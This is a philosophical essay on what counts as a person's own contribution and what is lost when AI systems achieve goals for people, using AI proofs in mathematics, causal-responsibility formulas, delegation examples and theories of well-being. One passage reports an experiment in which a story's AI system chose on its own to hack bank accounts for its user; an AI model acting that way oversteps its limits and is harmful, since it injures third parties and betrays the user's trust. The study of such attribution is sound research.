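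After AI has proved a theorem, a person can still prove it in her own way, just as she can climb a mountain that someone else has climbed, but she can no longer be the first. Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for over a decade according to Landymore, had a proposed proof of under 1,000 pages when Alpöge's appeared. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted Masullo's proof that day in *Hurried Announcement* (2026), although the plan had been to give Masullo a year at Stanford to polish it. Vakil wrote that the checking had gone well so far, but Calegari doubts that the proof will hold up. If it does, Masullo will have proved the hypothesis himself, though he has missed the chance to publish the first confirmed proof.

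### Wanting people to do it together

Vakil stressed that Masullo's proof was "all human, with no AI", and this mattered most to some readers. "I want the story today to be about human achievement," wrote theHigherGeometer (2026), a contributor to a social network for mathematicians, who planned to read Masullo's proof and not the "inscrutable" one. This is a goal of joint participation, because the writer had not proved the hypothesis and didn't ask to, but wanted one of "us" to do it. Calegari dislikes this view and calls the supposed battle between humans and machines a false dichotomy.

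The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* involves a different joint goal. It protests a Caltech event in which participants would prompt AI systems to solve research problems, using two million dollars' worth of AI credits from Anthropic and OpenAI. The letter accuses AI companies of misinforming the public about what mathematical research is for. Besides solving problems, mathematicians explain their methods to one another, train students, and avoid taking a result from someone who has nearly reached it. The letter also mentions damage to careers and unpaid checking work, so the signatories' anger is weak evidence that they value their own part. The substitution test requires a substitute that leaves them no worse off, and their case would not meet that condition.

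Calegari worries about what happens to a field once its famous problem is solved. After group theorists announced in 1983 that they had classified all the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, interest in the subject cooled, although rich questions remained. He wants mathematicians to treat fields where AI has just made rapid progress as ready for more work, and to hire people who work in them.

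The table sorts these goals by their status in early December 2026. When people didn't state a goal outright, the table lists the one their work or words suggest.

| Goal | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| To know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true (Hilbert) | Outcome-only | Met |
| To know whether VP and VNP differ | Outcome-only | Met |
| To get from VP ≠ VNP a technique for P versus NP (complexity theorists) | Outcome-only | Unmet |
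| To see P versus NP settled (Fortnow) | Outcome-only | Open |
| To understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true (Calegari) | Participatory | Open |
| To prove the Riemann hypothesis oneself (Masullo) | Participatory | Open |
| To publish the first confirmed proof of it | Participatory | Unmet |
| For the day's story to be one of human achievement (theHigherGeometer) | Joint | Open: it depends largely on Masullo's proof |
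| To keep fields alive after their main problems fall (Calegari) | Joint | Open |

### How far to trust what they said

Nearly all these statements date from after AI had begun to prove famous conjectures, when it had become convenient to value understanding over being first. Some earlier evidence suggests that mathematicians used to care more about being first. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in the summer of 2026, before the Riemann proof, Terence Tao called on them to put less emphasis on it and more on digesting proofs. McBurnett quotes him as wanting each result "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao probably wouldn't have needed to ask if his colleagues had cared only about understanding. Calegari says he keeps telling his students that it isn't a race, which suggests that some of them think it is. The evidence that Calegari himself values understanding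 is stronger, because a thirty-year attachment to Apéry's proof is hard to invent after the fact.

In a 2022 article, which he quotes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow described a "dream task" in which an AI system would take one of his research papers, fill in the details of its informal proofs and verify them. He now writes that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years. AI has achieved his goal and gone beyond it, and he doesn't complain. But the 2022 goal assumed that he would still write the paper, and he had no reason to say whether he cared about that role when AI couldn't yet take it over.

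Brian Conrad, the Stanford mathematician who had been checking Masullo's work, made a similar assumption about proofs in general. He told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Calegari replies that this attitude belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. At that time, a mathematician who wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis didn't have to say whether she wanted to settle it, understand it or be the one who proved it, because proving it would have meant doing all three.

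Alpöge has certainly settled it, though he says he doesn't yet understand all of the proof. It is harder to say whether he proved it himself. Calegari first compared him to someone who finds a book containing the proof and takes it off the shelf. After a reader objected, Calegari agreed that the comparison wrongly suggested Alpöge lacked agency, and added that he did not know how to judge what Alpöge had achieved.

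## What counts as a person's own effort when an AI system does the work

Calegari could not judge what Alpöge had achieved, and Sen's definitions would not have helped him much. Instrumental success requires a person to play an active part in getting what she wants, but Sen does not say how active she must be. Whether she worked with an AI system for a month or typed five words, she did something and got what she wanted.

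A person's contribution is what she did towards a result. It has three components: the difference it made, the skill and effort it took, and how much it directed the work. A contribution can have one without the others. For example, a transplant may depend on a courier who rushes the donor kidney across a city, but he has no say in the operation.

Suppose Ruth wants to keep her village library open. The council will pay for it if the library has an adequate grant application ready by Friday. She could write the application herself, ask an AI system to write it, or share the work with the system.

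### The difference it made

The simplest way to tell whether Ruth made a difference is the but-for test, under which she did if the result would not have happened without her. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation when courts decide who caused an injury. The test fails when there is more than one sufficient cause. If Ruth and two AI agents each finish an adequate draft when one is enough, the library would still have had an application without Ruth's draft, so by this test she made no difference. The same is true of each agent, so by this test none of the three caused the library to have an application.

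The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl worked out a more forgiving account. In their view, an action can cause a result that didn't depend on it as things stood, provided that the result would have depended on it had certain other things been different. In plain words, they require that:

1. the action and the result both happened;
2. with some other factors set in a suitable way, the result would have failed without the action;
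3. the supposed cause includes nothing superfluous, such as a sneeze as the arsonist drops the match.

The hard part is deciding which settings are suitable. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. If we may suppose that Suzy didn't throw, whether the bottle shatters depends on Billy's throw, which would then count as a cause too. Halpern and Pearl rule this out by also requiring that a cause still produce the effect when we restore other events to what actually happened. Billy's throw fails this requirement because his rock never hit the bottle, and when we restore that fact, his throw can't shatter it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplifies the rule by letting us hold other factors only at their actual values.

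Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned the original account into a score. If an action is a cause of a result, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the result depends on that action. If it isn't a cause, the score is 0. When a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five of his other supporters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each supporter scores 1/6. If he wins by 6 to 5, each of them scores 1.

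The library would depend on Ruth's draft only if both agents' drafts were removed, so *k* = 2 and her degree of responsibility is 1/3. Chockler and Halpern get the same figure for a computer system that meets a requirement in three separate states when one would be enough.

Ruth may not know in advance whether the agents will finish. Chockler and Halpern deal with this uncertainty by averaging the score over the possibilities. They call the average the "degree of blame", a name that fits poorly when the result is good. If each agent independently has an even chance of finishing, Ruth scores 1 if neither does, 1/2 if one does and 1/3 if both do. Her average is 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 7/12.

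These figures depend on how we count the agents. If both run on the same model and would succeed or fail together, we could treat them as one cause, which would raise Ruth's score with three finished drafts from 1/3 to 1/2. If we count a hundred copies separately, her score falls to 1/101. Halpern gives a similar case in which one voter controls eight votes and another controls three. The voter with three votes scores 0 if each voter must cast all their votes together, and 1/2 if they can split them. Halpern considers it a strength of the approach that it turns such disputes into disputes about which model best describes the situation. But this means we can't determine a person's contribution from the formula alone.

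### An AI system held in reserve

Suppose a single AI system will write the application on Thursday night if Ruth hasn't finished by then. She finishes on Wednesday, so the system does nothing. She again makes no difference under the but-for test.

Taken literally, Chockler and Halpern's definition gives Ruth a score of 1. The system actually did nothing, and if we hold that fixed and remove her draft, there would have been no application. We didn't have to change anything else, so *k* = 0. But this imagines the system idle on the night when it was supposed to step in. Chockler and Halpern notice the same oddity in the case of the rocks, where Suzy scores 1 only if we imagine Billy's accurate throw missing. If we rule out such scenarios, we have to imagine that Billy never threw, or that someone had switched Ruth's system off. Either is one change, so the score drops to 1/2.

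They never quite choose between the two figures. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) uses a later version of the score that also counts the factors we hold fixed. Under this version, Ruth scores 1/2 when the AI system is in reserve and still scores 1/3 when there are three drafts.

For judging Ruth's contribution, 1 seems the better answer, because she did all the work that anybody did, even with an AI system in reserve. 1/2 better measures how badly the library needed her. People could now ask a capable AI system to do a great many tasks. If that availability counted against them, everyone who writes their own applications would have lost half their contribution without doing anything differently.

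A worse problem is that the score can be highest when the person does almost nothing. Suppose the AI system writes the whole application and then waits for somebody to press "send". Ruth presses it, and nobody else would have. Her score is 1, three times what she got for writing a complete draft alongside the two agents. Chockler and Halpern accept a similar result for a child who pokes at a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father. The child's degree of responsibility is 1, although his degree of blame may be 0 because he had no idea what would happen.

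They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and consider giving some causes more weight than others. The weighted score is the weight of the person's action divided by the sum of that weight and the weight of whatever else must change. Weighting doesn't lower Ruth's score for pressing the button. Nothing else must change, so her weight is divided by itself and she scores 1, however little weight we give to pressing a button.

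### The skill and effort in it

Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarizes her theory that an achievement must be both difficult and competently done. Pressing a button is too easy to qualify. Winning at chess can be an achievement, unlike winning the lottery.

How difficult a task is depends on the person. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for Bradford's Jim, who has one arm, but not for most adults. For the same reason, we can't infer how much effort someone made from how much help she had. If Ruth is dyslexic and an AI system reads her sentences back to her, she may still work harder on the application than a fluent writer who uses no AI.

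Competence is meant to exclude luck. Bradford calls it competent causation, which roughly means that the person must know what she is doing. As von Kriegstein (2019) explains in *Succeeding Competently*, Bradford measures it by taking the total weight of the person's justified true beliefs about how her actions lead to the result, and dividing it by the total weight of all the justified true beliefs she could have had about it. Beliefs that cover more of the causal chain weigh more. If her beliefs weigh 15 out of a possible 20, her degree of competence is 0.75.

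By this measure, hardly anyone uses AI very competently. Ruth may know that she gets a better draft when she lists the council's criteria, but she knows almost nothing about how a language model turns her request into paragraphs, which is a large part of the causal chain.

Bradford describes a competent driver, Rudy, who believes that his car runs on AA batteries. Bradford thinks Rudy would drive more competently if he understood the engine, but von Kriegstein objects that he would only be a better mechanic. Knowledge isn't enough for competence either, since Rudy's friend Ben could learn every fact about driving and still be unable to drive. Similarly, someone can be good at getting work out of an AI system without knowing how it works, and an expert on neural networks may be bad at using one.

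Von Kriegstein proposes instead that a person reaches a goal competently only if her actions make success likely and she acts that way for this reason. This is more plausible, but a reliable AI system makes the condition very easy to meet. Ruth meets it by typing "apply for the library grant", because typing this makes success likely and that is why she does it. Von Kriegstein needn't count her success as an achievement, since the condition is only one requirement for an achievement and what she did wasn't difficult.

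Sen's agency achievement, unlike Bradford's achievement, doesn't have to be difficult. A person who easily gets something she set out to get has still succeeded as an agent. So skill and effort affect how large her part was, but a lack of effort doesn't show that she had no part.

*Artificial achievements* (2023) applies Bradford's criteria to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and concludes that the achievement belonged to the system. A DeepMind programmer, Aja Huang, placed AlphaGo's stones on the board during the match but had no part in choosing the moves. His real contribution was helping to build the system beforehand. Any fair measure of a person's skill and effort has to include such earlier work.

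### How far it directed the work

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) argues that readers can't tell from the finished text who directed the work. It contrasts two students who hand in essays. One typed every word, but an AI system proposed the thesis and rearranged the main paragraphs. The other had the system do all the writing, but specified each aim and constraint over a hundred messages.

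CoTrace is a tool that measures how much the person and the AI each contributed to a goal, based on their conversation. It uses language models to split the goal into an outcome, such as a day's itinerary for New York, and the requirements that outcome should meet, such as a rest after lunch. It then traces each requirement to the messages that introduced or prompted it. Finally, it adds up the influence of each party's messages, with separate totals for shaping the goal and for carrying it out.

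In 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning, users did 75 to 89 per cent of the shaping and AI systems did 96 to 99 per cent of the execution. The systems rarely set the overall aim but supplied many of the detailed requirements, and in data analysis they ended up supplying more of these than the users did. The identifiable systems included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well behind the best, so the shares may have changed.

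People sometimes discover what they want only when they see what the AI system has made. In a sample of 30 requirements that users had added under the system's influence, 60 per cent came after it had produced something for them to react to. If Ruth reads a draft and realizes that it should mention the children's reading group, she is directing the work, because she saw what was missing. But the draft also influenced her request, since a different one might have led her to ask for something else.

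People often give up detailed decisions on purpose. Chai and Railton (2025) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI* that a driverless taxi would be useless if passengers had to specify every action on the way. The passenger names the destination, and the car works out the rest. They write that in most current uses of AI agents, people set the final goal while the system forms plans and sub-goals.

An experiment suggests that this division affects whom people see as the cause. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave participants a story about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much the user and the system had each caused the losses. The story had three versions, each with just over 50 participants.

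| Who decided what | User's rating | AI system's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose both the goal (making money) and the means (hacking). | 82 | 62 |
| The user chose the goal, and the system chose the means. | 51 | 80 |
| The system chose both. | 48 | 78 |

When the system had chosen the means, the user's rating was about the same whether or not she had set the goal. If people judged good results in the same way, someone who asks an AI system to get a grant and leaves the rest to it would get little of the credit.

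People may not judge credit and blame in the same way. In the middle version, the user made an innocent request and the system committed a crime, so participants may have been excusing her more than judging how much she contributed. *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) argues that using generative AI affects credit and blame differently. A low rating for causing a theft is therefore weak evidence about how much credit Ruth deserves for a grant.

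### Acting through a proxy and acting together

Philosophers had accounts of acting with and through others long before anyone could hand a task to an AI system. In *Proxy Agency in Collective Action* (2014), Kirk Ludwig explains why a company has announced a merger when its spokesperson announces it. On his account, the group has given the spokesperson a status, and its members contribute to the announcement by giving and upholding that status.

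Similarly, if Ruth authorizes an AI agent to submit forms in her name and it submits the grant application, she has applied for the grant, and the council will hold her to the promises in the form. The application can be hers even if the agent is only a tool and, unlike a spokesperson, may not understand or accept its role. She would also have applied if she had used a rubber stamp.

Proxy agency explains whose act it was, but not how much that person contributed to it. When a solicitor signs the contract for a house on a client's behalf, the client has bought the house, whether he spent a year negotiating the price or left everything to the solicitor.

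Michael Bratman's account of acting together in *Shared Agency* (2014) requires more of each person. Roughly, each must intend that they do the thing together, through both people's intentions and with plans that fit together. If two people each intend that they paint a house together, but one plans to paint it all red and the other all blue, their plans don't yet fit. They must also respond to each other as they act.

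It is debatable whether an AI system can have the kind of intentions Bratman requires. Chai and Railton list joint planning among the capacities of more sophisticated agents, beyond the seven they begin with. But we can still ask whether Ruth does her part in the joint work. She is doing what a partner would do if she changes her outline when the system finds a gap in the accounts and supplies the missing figures when it gets stuck, but not if she types one sentence and goes to bed.

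### A ladder of delegation

Ruth could hand over more or less of the work. The cases in which she does the least involve a personal agent, an AI system that acts through a user's own accounts. It might read her email and submit a form before she has asked for anything.

The table assumes that nobody else would have applied for the grant. The figures under "difference" are degrees of responsibility.

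| Rung | What Ruth does | Difference | Skill and effort | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task with AI help | She writes the application, and a system checks her sums. | 1 | High | Nearly all of it |
| Specifying and revising | She lists the points to make and sends back two drafts. | 1 | Moderate | The aims and many of the details |
| Delegating in a sentence | She types "apply for the library grant". | 1 | Very low | The goal only |
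| Approving a proposal | Her agent suggests applying, and she taps "yes". | 1, if it would not apply without her | Very low, unless she studies the proposal | A veto |
| Having a wish anticipated | Nothing. Her agent reads her email, sees that she is worried about the library, and applies. | 0, unless setting up the agent counts | None on this task | None |

The first four rungs can all score 1 for difference, so skill and direction separate them. A person doesn't always contribute more on a given rung than on the one below. If Ruth studies her agent's proposal for an hour and notices that it promises Sunday opening, which the volunteers can't staff, she contributes more by approving a corrected version than she would have by typing a sentence.

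Approval can also contribute almost nothing. An agent might submit an application after 24 hours unless Ruth objects, whether or not she taps "yes". Or she may approve forty proposals without reading any of them. She directs the work through her veto only if she would have used it on a bad proposal.

Even on the lowest rung, Ruth made a difference, because the agent couldn't have applied if she hadn't connected her email account. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives connecting it a score of 1.

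Suppose she connected the account months earlier so that the agent could sort her receipts. It would be strange to conclude that she played an active part in winning the grant. She wasn't trying to save the library, so she fails von Kriegstein's condition that she act as she did because it would make success likely. She may have effective freedom if the agent applied because she would have wanted it to, but she doesn't have instrumental success. If she had instead told the agent in the spring to look out for library grants, she would have delegated the task in one sentence, even though the result came much later.

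### Whether delegating is instrumental success

There is a good case for counting a one-sentence request as a person's own effort. Keleher requires only that a person play "some role", and she counts lobbying politicians for peace, although the politicians then do the negotiating. Crocker's indirect agency likewise covers someone who posts a letter. Ruth made her request freely and on purpose, and the library has its grant because of it.

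We also give people credit for work that others carry out. A building is considered the architect's even though she may not have laid any of the bricks. A restaurant owner can be proud of a meal he didn't cook. If they played an active part in these results, it seems unfair to deny that Ruth did too merely because an AI system did the writing.

But the credit that the architect and the restaurant owner get seems to rest on judgement that a one-line request lacks. The architect decided where the light would fall and how the roof would stay up, and the builders worked from her drawings. The restaurant owner chose the cook, tasted the sauces and took the bad dishes off the menu. Someone who asks an architect for a four-bedroom house is her client, and nobody thinks he designed it. Ruth's five-word request makes her more like the client than the architect.

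The number of words isn't a reliable guide to judgement, though. A general can order a retreat in one word after a night of weighing the alternatives. If Ruth had spent weeks comparing funds and realized that only this one would accept a library run by volunteers, her five-word request would be the result of that work. To know how much judgement went into a request, we need to know what the person considered and rejected, and the conversation may not show that.

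*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper on working with AI, points out that a record of who contributed what can't determine whether the AI system's share should reduce a person's professional credit. Even with a complete record, the answer depends on what the credit is for. A prize for the best-written application should take account of who wrote it, but a vote of thanks for saving the library might go to whoever realized it needed a grant.

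The client got a house built even though he didn't design it, which suggests that Ruth has instrumental success in her goal of keeping the library open, even though her contribution was small. If she had also wanted to write the application herself, typing five words would give her no success of either kind in that goal. So whether delegation counts as instrumental success depends on the goal, and a person can play an active part in achieving a goal without playing a large one.

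The number of instrumental successes is therefore a poor measure of how much people are doing. In the earlier example, AI systems helped a person meet nine of her ten goals, and she played an active part in two of those nine. Suppose she now types a one-sentence request for each of the other seven, which her agent had previously anticipated. Her instrumental successes rise from two to nine, although she has only typed seven sentences.

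## What is lost when goals are met without one's own effort

Ruth's five-word request spared her days of work and still kept the library open. If the library was all she cared about, she seems only to have gained. Whether she also lost something by doing so little depends on what makes a person's life go well, and philosophers disagree about that. Some think she lost something only if she wanted to do more. Others think doing difficult things is good in itself, whether or not a person wants to do them.

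### Nozick's result machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give a person any experience she liked. She would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. He argued that we also want to be a certain sort of person, and that someone who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor cowardly.

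He then imagined further machines, each supplying something the earlier ones lack. A transformation machine turns people into whatever they want to be. For those who want to make a difference in the world, a result machine "produces in the world any result you would produce".

In the experience machine, the novelist believes in a book that doesn't exist. The result machine produces a real book that people read, and she can know that she didn't write it. The only thing missing is her own work of writing it. The book also depends on what she is like, since the machine would have produced a different one for somebody else. She has realized success, and probably effective freedom, but no instrumental success.

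Nozick found these machines disturbing because they live our lives for us. He suggested that perhaps we want to live our own lives in contact with reality, which no machine can do for us. But a dishwasher is a result machine for clean plates, and hardly anyone feels that it is living their life for them, so we still need to know why writing a novel is different from washing dishes.

AI systems also differ from Nozick's machine, which produces only what its user would have produced anyway and so only saves her time. An AI system can give its user results she could never have produced herself, or not for years. Any account of what she loses by not doing the work has to weigh that loss against this gain.

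### If a good life means getting what one wants

The simplest form of the desire-satisfaction theory measures a person's well-being by how far she gets what she desires (Heathwood, 2019, *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*). On this view, the dishwasher's owner loses nothing because she never wanted to wash plates, but the novelist loses something if she wanted to write the book herself.

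Heathwood distinguishes two senses of wanting. In the weaker sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get. In the stronger sense, she is genuinely attracted to it, and he thinks this is the sense that matters for well-being. A commuter wants to drive only in the weaker sense, so he loses nothing if a driverless car takes him to work, but an amateur racing driver is attracted to driving itself and would lose a good deal.

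We can't always tell from people's behaviour which sense applies. In interviews for *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), one student on an introductory programming course said, "I definitely feel less accomplished after I use AI". The same student recognized that working alone would build more genuine competence, but felt too dependent on AI to do it. Judging by behaviour alone, we would conclude that the student didn't care about having a part in the work. But the student reported missing a feeling, and a program could restore that feeling by tricking students into believing they had solved every exercise alone, even though they hadn't.

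The simple theory also implies that people benefit when their desires are satisfied, even desires that have little to do with their own lives, such as a wish that a stranger on a train will recover from an illness. Barrett (2025) avoids this by proposing that something is good for a person when she desires it *for her own sake*. An aid worker who wants a famine to end usually wants this for the sake of the hungry, so on Barrett's theory its end does not in itself make her life go better. If she also wanted, for her own sake, to help end it, she is slightly worse off when AI systems end it without her, even though what she cared about most has happened.

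Every theory of this kind faces the difficulty that desires change. People who leave their work to AI for years may stop wanting to do it, and if only their present desires count, their loss then disappears. When Nozick returned to the experience machine in 1989, he argued that a connection to reality matters whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it matters. If he is right, a pill that removed people's wish to take part would only hide the loss from them. A desire theorist can ask why it is bad to miss something one doesn't want even after careful thought. That is a good reply about washing up, but it is much less convincing about a father who has stopped wanting to raise his daughter.

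### If a good life means succeeding at what one pursues

Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, distinguishes goals from mere desires. A person has a goal only if she intends to do something towards it, and she achieves it only if her own efforts help to bring it about. In one of his examples, a man starts a company to get rich, but it goes bankrupt, and then an uncle dies and leaves him millions. He is now rich, but he hasn't achieved his goal, because the money didn't come from his own efforts.

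An entrepreneur whose company makes him rich may benefit in three ways. He has the money, he may have become more capable by working for it, and he has achieved his goal. A result machine would give him only the money. Portmore uses "achievementists" for philosophers who think the achievement can add something beyond the money and the increased capability.

Even someone who isn't an achievementist can regret losing the second benefit. *Against frictionless AI* cites evidence that people who use AI acquire fewer skills and do worse when they can't use it. But that loss is partly practical, and a person could make up for it by practising on something else.

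Success theories differ over whether the person's own effort is necessary:

- **Simon Keller**, in *Welfare and the Achievement of Goals* (2004), requires it. He also holds that the more productive effort a person devotes to a goal, the more she benefits from achieving it. The goal needn't be worthwhile. Someone who sets out to count the blades of grass in a park benefits when he finishes.
- **T. M. Scanlon** counts only rational goals, so the grass counter may gain nothing. Portmore classes him as an achievementist, and on that reading he requires some effort too, though not that more effort should bring more benefit.
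- **Joseph Raz**, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), ties well-being to success in worthwhile goals that a person has willingly taken up, above all those that shape much of her life, such as a career. Nobody can have a career on her behalf, so she has to be active. But she needn't bring about every result within it. A doctor can have a successful career even if a machine reads all the X-rays.

The University of Kansas' *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest ‘Oxford Handbook’* describes a newer theory that defines the most essential part of well-being as having personal values and realizing them through one's own agency.

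Portmore agrees with Keller that people gain more from success when they have invested more in it. He imagines Abe, who believes that he can reach his goal just by pressing a button on his TV remote once, and Bert, who believes that he must press one for an hour a day for a year. Carl is in Bert's position, but his button is twice as stiff and gives him twice as many aches. All three want success equally badly, but it seems to matter more to Bert than to Abe, and more to Carl than to Bert. Keller could explain this by their effort. Portmore explains it by how much each of them has sacrificed, and thinks that success benefits people partly by redeeming their sacrifices. The two explanations differ when someone loves her work, because she may put in enormous effort while sacrificing very little.

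### If difficult accomplishment is good in itself

The theories so far depend on what the person wants or pursues, but Bradford, in *The Value of Achievements*, argues that achievements are valuable because they are difficult. In her view, the will is a characteristic human capacity, and exercising it is good in itself. A review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares writing a dissertation with getting the same knowledge from a magic pill, which would leave out the value of having written the dissertation.

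Bradford's theory, which ties achievement to difficulty, explains why a dishwasher is harmless. Washing dishes is easy, so a machine that does it takes away hardly any achievement. A machine that writes a person's novels takes away a great deal, because novels are hard to write.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka also thinks that difficulty largely explains why some achievements are greater than others, and he gives extra weight to those with valuable goals. But Portmore notes that Hurka is discussing what is good, not necessarily what is good *for* the achiever. In *Achievement, wellbeing, and value*, Bradford (2016) considers whether achievement is part of well-being, an intrinsic good, or a source of meaning. If it is only an intrinsic good, the world contains less value when a machine writes the novel, but the novelist may be no worse off.

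One objection to these theories is that they give success too little importance. Von Kriegstein (2024) argues that an achievement requires success, but that perfectionism like Hurka's, which values exercising our rational capacities, barely distinguishes success from failure. A brilliantly planned expedition that turns back just below the summit exercises those capacities about as much as one that reaches it. Bradford accepts that a difficult, competent failure can be an achievement and have value as one. If most of the value is in the striving, a climber or scientist whom AI overtakes keeps what she has already earned and loses only the striving she would have done later.

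### Minding that somebody else did it

Suppose a man runs into the sea to save a drowning child, and a stronger swimmer reaches her first. He is glad she is safe but minds that he wasn't the one who saved her. Many people would think a little less of him for this, and they might also think less of an aid worker who felt cheated when a famine ended without her help.

The philosopher Bernard Williams examined a similar complaint in *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence* (1976). Critics may accuse someone of moral self-indulgence if he refuses to do something distasteful that would have the best results, because he seems to care more about his moral purity than about the people he could help. Williams thought this accusation was sometimes unfair. A generous person focuses on the people who need help, and he becomes self-indulgent when he focuses instead on being generous.

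Which description fits the man on the beach depends on what he would have given up to be the rescuer. If he wishes the other swimmer had been slower, even at some risk to the child, he is putting himself before her. If he only wishes he had been standing nearer, with the child just as safe, he isn't wishing anything worse for her. His regret may be a little vain, but he may still have lost something.

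The urgency of a goal affects what a person ought to think about. Someone who wants a drowning child saved shouldn't be thinking about his own part at all, and neither should the aid worker while people are starving. In his Tanner Lecture on well-being, Scanlon argues that the concept of well-being has surprisingly little role in the thinking of the person whose life it is. This suggests how the aid worker could have lost something that she would be wrong to dwell on, though a friend could still be sorry for her.

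### A cure that arrives ten years early

Suppose Helen has worked for fifteen years on a disease that kills 3,000 children a year, and has given up a lot to do so. She would have found a cure after another ten years. An AI system finds it now, without using her work, saving 30,000 children who would otherwise have died.

| Theory | What Helen gains | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Simple desire theory | The cure she wanted, ten years sooner | Nothing, unless she wanted to be the one to find it |
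| Barrett's desire theory | Nothing directly, if she wanted the cure for the children's sake | Any part in it that she wanted for her own sake |
| Keller | Nothing from the cure as an achievement: it is a windfall | The benefit of achieving it through 25 years of productive effort |
| Portmore | The same | The chance for the cure to redeem what she gave up |
| Raz | Time to pursue something else worthwhile | A major success in her career, though the career may still go well |
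| Bradford and Hurka | Time for another difficult project | The difficult work still to come, and the completed achievement |

Helen's new student joined the laboratory last week and has sacrificed almost nothing. On Portmore's account, she therefore has little to redeem and loses much less than Helen. On Keller's account, if she would have worked on the cure for ten years, she loses the benefit that effort would have brought her.

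Helen's loss would also be smaller if the AI system had relied on her published data. Her effort would then have been productive, and by Portmore's definition she would have partly achieved her goal. Many researchers whose papers an AI system draws on could be in this position without knowing it.

Portmore separates achieving something from making a mark on the world. Alexander Fleming made an enormous mark by discovering that a mould killed bacteria, but Portmore calls the discovery a windfall because the mould got into cultures that Fleming had failed to protect. If Helen mainly wanted to leave her mark, a lucky accident would have served her as well as another ten years of work, but the AI system has taken away her chance to leave that mark too.

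None of this could justify delaying the cure. If each child would otherwise have lost sixty years, the early cure saves 1.8 million years of life. Even if missing her achievement were as bad for Helen as losing ten years of good life, which is a generous estimate, it would take 180,000 researchers with losses like hers to equal that. Someone who compares people's claims one at a time, rather than adding up benefits, would also reject the delay, because each child has more at stake than Helen.

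Adding up benefits and comparing people one at a time give different answers when the illness is mild. Suppose the cure only prevents colds, and that a day with a cold is a tenth as bad as losing a day. If we add up the benefits, getting the cure ten years early outweighs Helen's loss once it spares people more than 36,500 days with a cold over those years, or 3,650 days a year. If we compare people one at a time, Helen has more at stake than anybody with a cold, so it might seem that she could ask everyone to wait.

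But having a lot at stake doesn't give her a claim. If a rival laboratory had found the cure first, Helen would have had no complaint against it, because nobody owed her an unsolved problem. Williams's defence of personal projects doesn't help her either. He objected to a morality that could require people to abandon their deepest commitments whenever that would produce more good overall, but Helen can't continue her fight against the disease because it is over, not because anyone is asking her to abandon it.

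Her loss can still count when respecting it doesn't leave the patients worse off. For instance, the hospital could ask her to help test the cure if she would do this as well as anyone else. This kind of loss can count for more when the goal isn't urgent. If a village wants a mural for its hall and an AI system could design one in an afternoon, the villagers may reasonably decide to spend the summer painting their own.

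### The achievement gap

If a rival laboratory beats Helen, its scientists have the achievement she missed, but if an AI system beats her, possibly nobody does. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, call such cases "achievement gaps". Their paper opens with Lee Sedol, who retired from Go three years after losing to AlphaGo because he would not be at the top even if he became number one. They also quote the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who felt that people might be losing more than they gained from the match, unlike in the conquest of a disease, which is what the AI system achieves in Helen's case.

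Danaher and Nyholm judge an achievement by the value of what the person produced, how far she, rather than luck, caused it, how much effort, time or stress it took, and how voluntary her actions were. They accept that great effort isn't always necessary. An opera that Mozart wrote easily might be as great an achievement as one that a lesser composer struggled over.

They argue that automation tends to reduce the first three even for people who keep their jobs. Some workers end up maintaining the machines, like a road crew that sets up the stage for a musician. Others follow a machine's orders, such as a warehouse worker who walks the route an algorithm has chosen. People who design a product and have machines make it fare best, but even they may lose credit for the details, as AlphaGo's programmers did when it found moves they hadn't foreseen.

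Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, replies that this could mean two things. The weak thesis is that automation removes some chances for achievement at work, and the strong thesis is that it removes more than it creates. Only the strong thesis would be alarming, and Scripter thinks the argument for it is missing a premise, since AI may make new achievements possible or free people for better ones. He finds warehouse picking a curious example of a threatened achievement. Workers who take orders from an algorithm have a real grievance, but he thinks it is better described as a loss of autonomy.

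This is a fair criticism of the 2020 argument, but Scripter's reply also assumes that people can turn to another goal that AI won't reach first. Helen could move to another disease, but if the same system is likely to cure that one before she does, the move only postpones her problem. Mathematicians had less reason to expect an open problem to stay open after the autumn of 2026, when AI systems settled so many in a few weeks. A different loss becomes more important in that situation. Scripter takes it from Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther, who describe "striving gaps", which arise when people can no longer rationally intend to bring about valuable results at work. Helen, for example, couldn't sensibly set out to cure a disease that she expects a machine to cure next month.

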